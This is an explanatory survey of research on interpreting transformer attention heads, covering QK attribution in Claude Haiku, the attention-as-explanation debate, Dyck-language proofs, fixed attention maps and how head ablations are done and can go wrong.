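Sometimes the attended word has no connection with the information a head uses. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for browsing a head's attention over a broad sample of text and applied it to Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. One head in the middle layers attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87.

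This head mostly attends between the names of places and people. Other examples suggested that it picks out the item that does not belong. Luger and colleagues tested this idea with 185 sentences, each stating that five cities were in one country when one was not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

That did not explain "a", which is not a place. The text was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. To find out what the vector at "a" contained, Luger and colleagues broke it into features. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that a separately trained network has learned to detect, and it usually corresponds to one recognisable kind of content. A Zambia feature was active at "a" and an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory", and this pair contributed more to the attention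 score than any other. They also found an earlier head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and writes Zambia features at "a". The later head was responding to the mismatch between Ivory Coast and the Zambia information that the earlier head had written at "a".

Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" removed the mismatch, and the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Replacing it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, gave a weight of 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, well above Zambia's figure but less than a third of Ivory Coast's. Something besides the mismatch must therefore have raised the original weight.

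The replacement is good evidence about the "Ivory" end of the link, but the evidence about the "a" end is weaker. Luger and colleagues identified the earlier head from where it attends and what it writes, and they don't report removing it. They also measured an attention weight rather than the model's prediction, so their result doesn't show whether this link affected the next word.

### How the choice of examples shapes the explanation

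A head's function can look quite different depending on which texts a researcher examines. Earlier work at Anthropic had described one head in an early layer of Haiku as part of a mechanism for measuring line width. It attends from one line break to the previous one and helps the model track the line's length. Luger and colleagues looked at a broader range of text and found that the head also does two unrelated things. Haiku's tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 after the first digit, and the head attends from the second piece to the first, as from "776" to "1" in 1776. It does the same with long words that are split, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

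Even with years, the head attended strongly only when the year was between 1000 and 1986, which Luger and colleagues found by trying one year after another in the same prompt. Nothing in the attention maps or the features had suggested a cut-off, and it remains unexplained.

Another head had appeared to select the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained one. In other settings, such as dialogues and sentiment classification, it attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat. Luger and colleagues think answering multiple-choice questions is one instance of this broader behaviour, but they have checked only a handful of examples and are not fully convinced.

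In a comment on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, the interpretability researcher Christopher Olah distinguishes a component that does several unrelated things from one that does a single thing but has been described wrongly. He imagines a neuron that a researcher labels a golden retriever detector, but which responds to floppy ears in several breeds. The answer-selection head probably does a single thing that has been described wrongly, while the line-width head seems to have several functions.

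Olah's comments also describe an explanation that failed. In Anthropic's early days, he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He saw patterns immediately and began to form partial explanations. When he returned to the full range of training text, "the story fell apart". The components he had assigned roles in arithmetic were doing other things, often as their main function. He calls the investigation very casual and gives no figures, so on its own it is only an anecdote, but HeadVis documents the same problem in detail in attention heads.

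A claim about what a head does in one task can be true even if the head has other functions. In sentences about Mary and John, the S-inhibition heads may do exactly what Wang and colleagues describe, but they may do something else in a news article. Readers may misinterpret a head's attention if they apply its name to new text and assume that a bright cell in the attention map means the same thing there.

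### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

The method that linked "Ivory" to Zambia is called QK attribution. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed it to explain why a head attends where it does. Because the query and the key are both linear functions of the residual stream, an attention score (before softmax) splits into separate terms. Suppose the stream at the attending position is a sum of features with strengths a and directions v, and the stream at the attended position is a sum of features with strengths b and directions w. Leaving aside the constant divisor √d, the score is then

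score = Σ_f Σ_g a_f b_g (v_f · W w_g) + remainder

where W is the matrix of the QK circuit. Each term belongs to one pair of features, with one from each position. The remainder contains constant terms and whatever part of the stream the features fail to capture.

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An attention map shows that heads attend from the last "Aunt" to "Sally", but not why. The attributions indicate that these heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. The information that Sally is an aunt came from the first "Aunt" rather than from the word "Sally" itself, and earlier heads had moved it to the position of "Sally".

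Related methods look for the same kind of information without a large dictionary of features. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) identify low-dimensional signals that a model writes into tokens and that cause heads to attend to those tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the space shared by queries and keys into interpretable parts.

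QK attribution improves on the word label by replacing it with a list of what the vector contains. But it explains the score of one position, and the weight on the map also depends on the scores of all the others. With a single competitor, a score of 3 gives a weight of 0.95 if the competitor scores 0, and 0.05 if it scores 6. Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions for the competing positions too, but they have no automatic way to find the positions that matter. The method can also miss the effect of word order, because many models add information about position when they compute queries and keys, after the point where the features are measured. And an attribution describes one example, which is why it did not reveal the cut-off at 1986.

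QK attribution does not test whether a feature causes anything. It is calculated from a single run, and a pair of features can account for most of an attention score even if removing the pair would leave the model's answer unchanged. Kamath and colleagues therefore ran separate experiments. In the Aunt Sally example, they weakened the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" in the keys of selected heads, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. The model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They also asked the model whether the color of a banana is yellow. Certain heads compare the stated color with the features at "banana", and the attributions showed which color features these heads respond to. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in their queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

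## Different attention maps, same output: the dispute over attention as explanation

When a model attends strongly to "waste" in a film review and calls the review negative, a reader will probably conclude that it did so because of that word. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this kind of conclusion in *Attention is not Explanation*. They argued that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither expectation held consistently, and researchers have disagreed since about how much these results show.

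### One attention layer on top of a recurrent network

Most of the models in the original dispute were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a running state as they go. Jain and Wallace used a BiLSTM, a common type that reads the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word, called a hidden state. A single attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight αₜ. The weights sum to 1, and the model predicts from the weighted sum of the hidden states. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a review is positive, the prediction is

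p = σ(Σₜ αₜ sₜ)

where sₜ is the score that the final layer gives to hidden state t, and σ converts the total into a probability. Each text has one row of attention weights, whereas a transformer has a whole table for every head.

Jain and Wallace trained these models to classify film reviews, tweets, news articles and hospital records, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They first compared the attention weights with two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word, here with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the prediction when the word is removed.

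They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews from the website IMDb, the mean τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the two rankings put about 68 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The mean between attention and leave-one-out scores was about 0.3. On messages about baseball or hockey, the correlation between attention and gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other.

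The recurrent network seems largely responsible for the weak correlation between attention weights and gradients. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with an encoder that handles each word separately, the correlation on IMDb rose to about 0.65. A BiLSTM's hidden state at "waste" can contain information from anywhere in the review, so the attention weight on that state doesn't apply only to that word.

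Low correlations are hard to interpret, though, because long texts contain many irrelevant words whose arbitrary ranking could lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that on nearly every dataset, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. Neely and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2021. As Chaszczewicz (2023) recounts in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, they found little agreement among a range of importance measures, so attention's disagreement with one of them doesn't show that attention is at fault.

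### Shuffled and substituted weights

The second test is closer to a causal experiment. Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed, changed only the attention weights, and let the final layer recompute the prediction. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times. The model had given one negative review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the median change after shuffling was 0.006. The changes were also small for many other texts, including some in which a single word had most of the weight.

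They then searched, separately for each text, for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets of weights to about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. The divergence was often close to the maximum. In the negative review, moving the weight from "waste" to "was" left the prediction at 0.01.

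The formula for p shows why this is possible. Suppose three hidden states have scores of −6, −4.6 and −3.2. Putting all the weight on the second gives a total of −4.6 and a probability of 0.01. Splitting the weight equally between the first and third gives the same total and the same probability, although the weight is now on entirely different states. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so there are 179 weights to adjust, and only the total has to stay the same. If the BiLSTM has encoded the negative sentiment in most of the hidden states, almost any weights will give about the same probability.

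One exception was a dataset of hospital records used to predict diabetes. When the model predicted that a patient had the disease, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in such records are nearly conclusive, so the prediction drops if the model attends to other words.

### Removing the most attended parts

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights identify which of the vectors entering the attention layer matter, regardless of what information those vectors carry from the original words. Their main models classified reviews and questions by topic or rating, with one attention layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences. They set chosen weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether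 the classification changed.

Removing the most attended sentence usually had more effect than removing a random one, which counts in favour of attention as an explanation. But in 84 to 90 per cent of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the classification. Only 8 to 12 per cent of documents changed classification when the most attended sentence was removed but not when the random one was.

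Serrano and Smith next removed items in order of attention weight until the classification changed, and compared this with removing them in an order based on gradients. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order changed the classification with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Attention did as well as or better than gradients in models that had no encoder and attended directly to separate word vectors. This fits Jain and Wallace's finding that attention agreed better with gradients when the encoder didn't mix information across words.

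A model may have used a sentence even if its classification stays the same without it. If several sentences each show that a question is about sport, any one of them may be enough to classify it, so no particular one is necessary.

### The reply: an alternative map needs a model that produces it

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substitution of weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, so the weights can't be set freely for each text. Jain and Wallace had found alternative weights one text at a time, without showing that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

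Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed tests that take the whole model into account. To check whether a model needs attention at all, they first trained versions whose attention weights were always equal. These did almost as well as the originals on two news datasets, so they dropped both datasets from the rest of the study because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also retrained the ordinary model from different random starting points to see how much its attention varied from that change alone. It varied little for short film-review excerpts but a lot for hospital records of patients without diabetes, which made the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those records less surprising.

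Next they trained an adversary, a complete model that had to match the original's predictions on all texts while its attention differed as much as possible. Finally, they tested whether each set of attention weights was useful to a much simpler model, which processes each word separately and combines the results using weights it is given. The table shows F1 scores, a measure of accuracy in which 1 is perfect.

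| Task | BiLSTM, learned attention | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, BiLSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Review excerpts | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

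The BiLSTM's weights helped the simple model on every task, most of all on diabetes, so they contain information about which words matter. The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both review tasks, but they were useful for anaemia.

Yet the adversarial models themselves predicted well. On IMDb, one had an F1 score of 0.905 even though its attention diverged from the original model's by an average of 0.615, close to the maximum. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to change on several of these tasks, but considerably less easy than Jain and Wallace's separate search for each text had suggested.

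The simple model is a limited test because it shows only whether the weights pick out informative words. An adversary's recurrent network can move the relevant information to the hidden state of an uninformative word and attend to it there. Its weights would then be useless to a model that processes each word separately, but they would still correctly show which hidden states the adversary used.

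### Faithful and plausible explanations

The two sides were partly arguing about different properties of an explanation, faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not the model worked that way. For example, highlighting "waste" in a negative review is plausible to anyone who has read the review, but whether it is faithful depends on what happens inside the model.

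Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, showed that a large attention weight in these recurrent models is not reliable evidence that the prediction depended on that position. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights are far from arbitrary and often point to informative words, but they did not show that the weights are faithful. They advise caution to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation", though they defend using attention for plausible explanations. Jain and Wallace's experiments could not rule out that use because they did not ask people to judge the explanations.

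Whether attention explains a model's output also depends on the task. Vashishth and colleagues, cited by Chaszczewicz, noted in 2019 that all three studies had concentrated on one type of language task, and argued that attention explains more in other types.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, showed 180 participants the predictions of a network that identifies birds in photographs. Some groups also saw one of eight kinds of explanation, and one group saw none. The participants then guessed which images the network would get right. Those who had seen heatmaps did not do significantly better than those who had seen no explanation. Participants rated the heatmaps' usefulness at 1.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for explanations based on concepts or contrasts, such as what would have to change for the network to name a different bird.

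The experiment used VGG-16, an image classifier without an attention layer, so it did not involve attention weights, despite the title. The heatmaps came from five other methods that estimate which parts of an image affected the result. The study is evidence that heatmaps may not help people predict a model's mistakes, but it has no bearing on whether a transformer's attention maps are faithful.

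### What changes in a transformer

Jain and Wallace limited their conclusions to the kinds of model they had tested, and Serrano and Smith warned that attention with several heads or many layers might behave differently. There are at least three reasons to expect a difference.

In a BiLSTM, words exchange information before the attention layer, so a model with equal attention weights still processes the text in order. A transformer relies on its attention heads for that exchange. Making all their maps uniform should therefore do more damage than in a BiLSTM, because a trained model would have no way to select which words to combine.

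Changing an attention weight in Jain and Wallace's models affects only one weighted sum and the prediction made from it. In a transformer, later layers may amplify the change or compensate for it, and a test on a single attention layer can't reveal either.

The third difference is the output. Many combinations of attention weights can preserve a single probability, but fewer can preserve a language model's scores for tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed a hint of this in Jain and Wallace's results, where shuffling the weights changed the output more for question answering on news articles than for the yes-or-no tasks.

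These differences make it harder to replace a transformer's attention maps without changing its output, but they don't make the maps easier to interpret. Information from different words mixes in the residual stream, as it did in the BiLSTM's hidden states, so the vector at a position doesn't represent only the word there. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT.

### Nested brackets and the balance condition

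In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), Wen, Liu and colleagues studied the question in transformers, using a task simple enough for proofs. The task uses Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The bounded version limits how deep the nesting can go. To predict which closing bracket may come next, a model must know the type of the most recent unclosed bracket.

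The textbook method for matching brackets uses a stack, a list to which a program adds each open bracket. When a closing bracket arrives, the program removes the most recent open bracket from the list. An attention head could imitate this by attending to the last unmatched open bracket. Ebrahimi and colleagues reported such stack-like attention in trained transformers in 2020, and Yao and colleagues showed mathematically in 2021 how a transformer could use it. A reader who saw this pattern would naturally believe they had found the transformer's algorithm.

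Wen and colleagues studied two-layer transformers in which the first layer reports only the type and depth of each bracket. They proved that, under mild conditions, such a model can predict optimally on texts of every length only if each matched pair of brackets cancels out in the second layer. With A for the attention weights and f for the vectors that the OV circuit makes, the requirement is

A(open) · f(open) + A(close) · f(close) = 0

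apart from a component that normalisation discards. They call this the balance condition, and they also proved that it is sufficient for a suitable choice of the model's other parts.

To predict correctly on texts of every length, a model must leave no remainder from matched pairs of brackets. Inserting the same matched pair repeatedly into a text with one unmatched bracket doesn't change the correct prediction. But if each pair leaves even a small remainder, the remainders add up and eventually become much larger than the unmatched bracket's contribution. Normalisation then shrinks the whole vector to a standard length, and the model can no longer determine which bracket to close.

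Many attention maps satisfy the condition. One model might give the open bracket a weight of 0.3 and its partner 0.1, with a vector for the partner that is three times as long and points the opposite way. Another might give both 0.2, with opposite vectors of equal length. The ratio of the two weights in each pair has to stay the same wherever the head attends from, but the head can divide its attention among pairs in many ways.

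Even uniform attention can solve the task. In "[{()", the vectors for the round brackets cancel, leaving the sum of the vectors for "[" at depth 1 and "{" at depth 2. If every combination of type and depth has its own direction, the MLP can identify the deeper bracket and predict "}". The OV circuit and the MLP do all the parsing, and the attention map is the same for every text of a given length. Wen and colleagues trained models with uniform attention to more than 99 per cent accuracy.

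A solution can exist without training finding it, so Wen and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, on sequences shorter than 28 brackets. All reached at least 97 per cent accuracy at predicting a closing bracket on sequences like those in training, but most of their attention maps were not stack-like. To see how much the maps varied, Wen and colleagues trained 40 copies of a model from different random starting points and compared the maps for one sequence of brackets. The average squared difference was 2.20 for models that received position information and 2.27 for those that did not, compared with 2.85 for random maps.

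There are two qualifications. First, when the first layer was fixed to one of the simple forms that the theorem assumes, the difference between copies fell to 0.24. The theorem allows many different maps in that setting, but training nearly always produced similar ones, although other forms of the first layer and other learning rates led to different maps. Second, the ordinary models did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, so they hadn't fully learned the rule. Adding a training penalty that encouraged balance improved their accuracy on long sequences.

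This is still strong evidence against inferring an algorithm from the attention map alone. Stack-like attention is one way to parse brackets, but the results here did not support the claim that transformers typically learn it. A map that looks meaningful can also be irrelevant to the model's task. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy its input, and its head attended to closing brackets. This pattern is easy to describe but doesn't help with copying, since the residual stream already carries each token to where the model needs it.

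"Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods" uses "myopic" for methods that examine one component by itself. The paper does not conclude that transformers are impossible to understand, and it describes its results as compatible with work that traces how the components of a particular model operate together.

### Replacing learned maps with constant ones

Another way to test how much attention maps matter is to stop them from responding to the input. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) did this in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* with BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They averaged each head's map over many texts, used that average for every text, and trained a small classifier on top of the otherwise unchanged model. When they replaced the maps in all heads, scores on six language tasks fell by an average of 8 per cent. Replacing only the maps in the half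 of the heads that depended least on the input made little difference.

The results behind this average differed widely between tasks. In the smaller version of RoBERTa, the score for labelling parts of speech stayed at 0.93, while the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.31. Losses were also larger in the models that had performed best to begin with, and when the models had to predict missing words, the task they had been trained on.

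An attention head still moves information when its map is constant. For recognising names of people and places, RoBERTa scored 0.92 with its own maps, 0.89 when Hassid and colleagues replaced them with constant averages, and 0.57 when they set the maps to zero, which removed the heads' output. The heads mattered for this task, but mostly through a pattern that was the same in every text, such as attending to neighbouring words. In such a case, the features specific to one sentence's map explain little of the output for that sentence.

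More recently, researchers have studied which tasks and which heads need attention maps that respond to the input. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained small transformers in two restricted forms. One had fixed random attention patterns. The other computed queries and keys with frozen random matrices, but its maps could still respond to the text because they depended on the residual stream, which changed during training.

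| Task | Standard transformer | Fixed random query and key matrices | Fixed random attention pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking balanced brackets of one type (accuracy) | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Sentiment of reviews (accuracy) | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Retrieving the value paired with a key (accuracy) | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Predicting educational web text (loss, lower is better) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

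Much of the 2019 dispute concerned sentiment classification, a task that turns out not to need learned attention. But a fixed attention pattern can't handle retrieval, because the position of the right value changes from one text to the next. On web text, the loss with a fixed pattern is equivalent to choosing among about 59 equally likely tokens, compared with 21 for learned attention. With random query and key matrices the figure is about 24, and Dong and colleagues found that these models still developed induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

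Results like these show what a transformer can learn to do without, but a transformer that has already been trained may still rely on it. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* They took language models with 124 million parameters, selected the quarter of heads whose maps varied least between texts, and fixed those maps at approximately their average. When they did this between 25 and 60 per cent of the way through training, the finished model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was about 0.7 per cent higher than normal. When they waited until training was over, it was 8.2 per cent higher. Fixing the maps earlier does less harm because the rest of the model can adapt during the remaining training. A model with a billion parameters adapted slightly better, and its perplexity rose by 0.5 per cent when the maps were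 fixed halfway through training.

The choice of heads also mattered, since fixing a random quarter of them, with the same number in each layer, nearly doubled the penalty. The heads with the most constant maps were mostly in early layers and spread their attention widely, but they still contributed to the model's performance. Li and colleagues compared fixing the maps of half the heads with removing those heads, continuing training for the same number of tokens in both cases. Perplexity rose by 2.5 per cent with fixed maps and by 3.0 per cent without the heads.

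## Removing a head: what ablation measures

A head with a fixed attention map still writes to the residual stream. Ablation replaces what the head writes, usually at every position, so it tests the whole head and not just its map. The size of the effect depends on what the researcher puts in place of the head's output.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of reference texts. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another text, drawn at random.

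Suppose that, along one direction in the residual stream, a head writes 11 when the right name is "Mary" and 9 when it is "John". Zero ablation replaces this value with 0, far below anything later layers received in training. Mean ablation replaces it with 10, a normal value that favours neither name. Resample ablation replaces it with 9 or 11, so in some sentences where the right name is "Mary", later layers receive the value for "John".

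| Method | What it removes | What stays | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the head writes | Nothing | Does the model need any output from this head? |
| Mean | Whatever varies across the reference texts | Whatever the reference texts have in common | Does the model need this head to respond to the differences between these texts? |
| Resample | Information specific to the current text | Whatever the texts have in common, plus details of the wrong text | What happens if this head responds to another text? |

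Wang and colleagues consider zero an arbitrary value, because later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Heimersheim and Nanda call mean ablation only "slightly more principled" than zero ablation. They also point out that ablation can remove several kinds of information at once. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a component might carry the name of the landmark, the language of the sentence or the fact that a location comes next, and losing any of these could make the answer wrong.

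Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that two ablation methods can give different answers that are both correct. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program to calculate what proportion of the characters so far are "x". The model's one active head takes only position information directly from the input. Zero ablation of that connection destroys the information, so the connection appears necessary. Because positions are the same in every text, resample ablation leaves the information intact, and the connection appears unnecessary. Three automatic search methods based on resampling had seemed to fail on this model, but only because earlier researchers compared their results with the connections that matter under zero ablation.

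*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which ablation does damage. It can delete information that the model needs, or it can insert a value that misleads later components, which is called spoofing. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage on average. For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as this constant, resample ablation nearly six times and mean ablation three times. Since none of these replacements contains information about the current sentence, Li and Janson attribute the extra damage to spoofing.

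Their constant also has a weakness. They fitted it to the task sentences, so it can preserve anything those sentences share, including information the model needs for the task.

### Choosing the reference texts

In an early version of their work, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over IOI sentences with the same template. Ablating the heads that detect a repeated name had little effect, although these heads are part of the mechanism. Every sentence repeated one of its names, so the average still indicated that a name was repeated, though not which one.

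Wang and colleagues solved this by averaging over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". These sentences have the same grammar but no repeated name. They averaged within each template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

Other details of the ablation also affect the result. To check their account of the task, Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head except the 26 they had identified, and ablated those 26 at positions where the account gives them no role. This left 87 per cent of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues found that this figure fell when they used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, or when they ignored the distinction between positions. It rose as they averaged over more reference sentences. When they ablated individual connections between components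 instead of whole components, the median was well above 100 per cent.

The choice of ablation method can reverse a conclusion about a single head. In a spare-time experiment posted to an online forum in 2026, a researcher looked for the head behind a feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. Zero ablation of one head in layer 12 reduced the feature's activity by 57 per cent, and the researcher had half drafted a write-up naming that head as the source. Mean ablation of the same head raised the activity by 7 per cent. The two methods do not always disagree. Ablating a different head reduced a second feature's activity by about 30 per cent under both methods.

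The 57 per cent drop under mean ablation is weak evidence that the head drives the feature. The researcher averaged over the test prompts, which all contained a repeated token, so the average may have kept some of the signal that the feature detects, as in the early IOI work. The result also comes from one layer of one model, and the researcher did not run resample ablation.

Zero and mean ablation agreed much more closely in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). Removing five selected heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 per cent with zero ablation and 36.3 per cent with mean ablation. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 per cent. Because the two methods gave such similar results, the effect is unlikely to come from the choice of replacement value.

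### Attention knockout: blocking one connection

None of these methods tests a particular cell of an attention map. Suppose a head attends from the final "to" to "Mary", and ablating it makes the model answer "John". The cause might be the loss of something the head wrote at the second "John", or of information it read from another word. So a head can be essential even if the cell with the highest attention weight contributes nothing.

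Attention knockout tests a single cell of the attention map. The researcher sets the score for one pair of positions to minus infinity before softmax, which makes their attention weight zero. The rest of the head keeps working, so the experiment shows whether the output depends on information passing directly between those two positions.

As with blocking attention to a sink, the other weights in the row increase so that the row still sums to 1. A change in the output could therefore come from those increases as well as from losing "Mary".

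In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues used knockout to study how models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They tested GPT-J and the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, each on about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly. They blocked connections to the last position in every head, over nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

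Blocking the words of the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues conclude that information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position before information about the subject.

Blocking all the heads in a layer together shows when information arrives but not which head brings it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes a narrower test, blocking a connection in a single head, which tests one cell of one attention map. However, information can take another route around a narrow block. To prevent this, *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) blocks connections in the last two layers of its model instead of one.

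Knockout also needs controls, since blocking any connection disturbs the computation. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studies how a model chooses between options that each have a name and a description. The paper blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers besides the connection of interest, such as those from one option to another.

### What pruning heads showed in 2019

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, reported that trained transformers could lose many of their heads with little effect. They used zero ablation on BERT and on an English-to-French translation model, which has an encoder that reads the English sentence and a decoder that writes the French one. The translation model scored 36.05 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

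When Michel and colleagues removed the encoder's 96 heads one at a time, only 8 of the removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and four of those improved it. No single removal lowered the score by more than 0.53 points. Most layers worked about as well with only one head. The clearest exception was the last layer that connects the decoder to the encoder, where keeping only the best head lowered the score by more than 13 points.

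They then removed heads cumulatively, starting with those that a gradient-based estimate ranked as least important. The translation model could lose 20 per cent of its heads and BERT 40 per cent without a noticeable decline, but performance fell sharply when more were removed. The limit depended on the task. A version of BERT trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews could lose up to 60 per cent of its heads.

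The prunable heads may still have been doing something. Michel and colleagues describe most heads as redundant *given the rest of the model*, which leaves open the possibility that another component was doing the same work or took it over. Their figures support this reading. When they removed 80 per cent of the encoder's heads together, the BLEU score fell by about six points, to around 30, even though removing heads one at a time had mostly not lowered it.

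Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found the same effect in image classifiers that combine attention blocks with another type, called Mamba blocks. Removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as removing them one at a time did in total.

A test set can also contain too few examples of what a head does to show the effect of removing it. Removing the head in Claude Haiku that joins the two pieces of a year such as 1776 would hardly change the average score on texts with few dates. Pruning results are good evidence of how many heads can be removed without much loss on a given test, but poor evidence of what those heads did.

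### A coding mistake that changes the ranking

All of this assumes that the researcher's code removes the intended head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, checked an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small and found that it did not remove the head it was supposed to.

Most software applies one large matrix, the output projection, to the joined outputs of a layer's heads. Before the projection, each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 small layer has its own block of 64 numbers. After it, each of the 768 numbers mixes contributions from every head. The program set a block of 64 numbers to zero after the projection, which removed a small part of every head's contribution. The correct place to zero a head's block is just before the projection, where *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) and *Which Attention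 Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) both ablate heads.

Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. The input is four random words followed by the first three again, and the model has to predict the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the wrong version had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. The mistake is easy to miss because the faulty program still produces a ranking of heads. Huang found the same problem in DistilGPT2, a smaller model based on GPT-2, where the correlation was 0.001.

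Accuracy was a poor measure of the effects of ablation. GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of the copying examples right, and removing a head can make the model much less confident without changing its top choice. The model got none of the sums right in a simple addition task, so ablation could not lower its accuracy. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which can change in both cases.

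With the correct code, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and measured their effects on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which corresponds to multiplying its probability by about 0.66. Huang compared this with 1,000 sets of five random heads, which had a mean effect of 0.029, and 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads, which had a mean effect of 0.051. None of the 2,000 sets had as large an effect as the chosen heads.

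So the heads matter for copying, but do they matter for copying in particular? Removing them also lowered the log-probability of the right answers in the addition task, by about two-thirds as much. Huang subtracted the effect on addition from the effect on copying and compared the result with that of random sets:

| Model and examples per task | Difference for the chosen heads | p-value against random sets |
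|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 200 | 0.139 | 0.078 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 | 0.056 | 0.274 |
| DistilGPT2, 200 | 0.492 | 0.001 |

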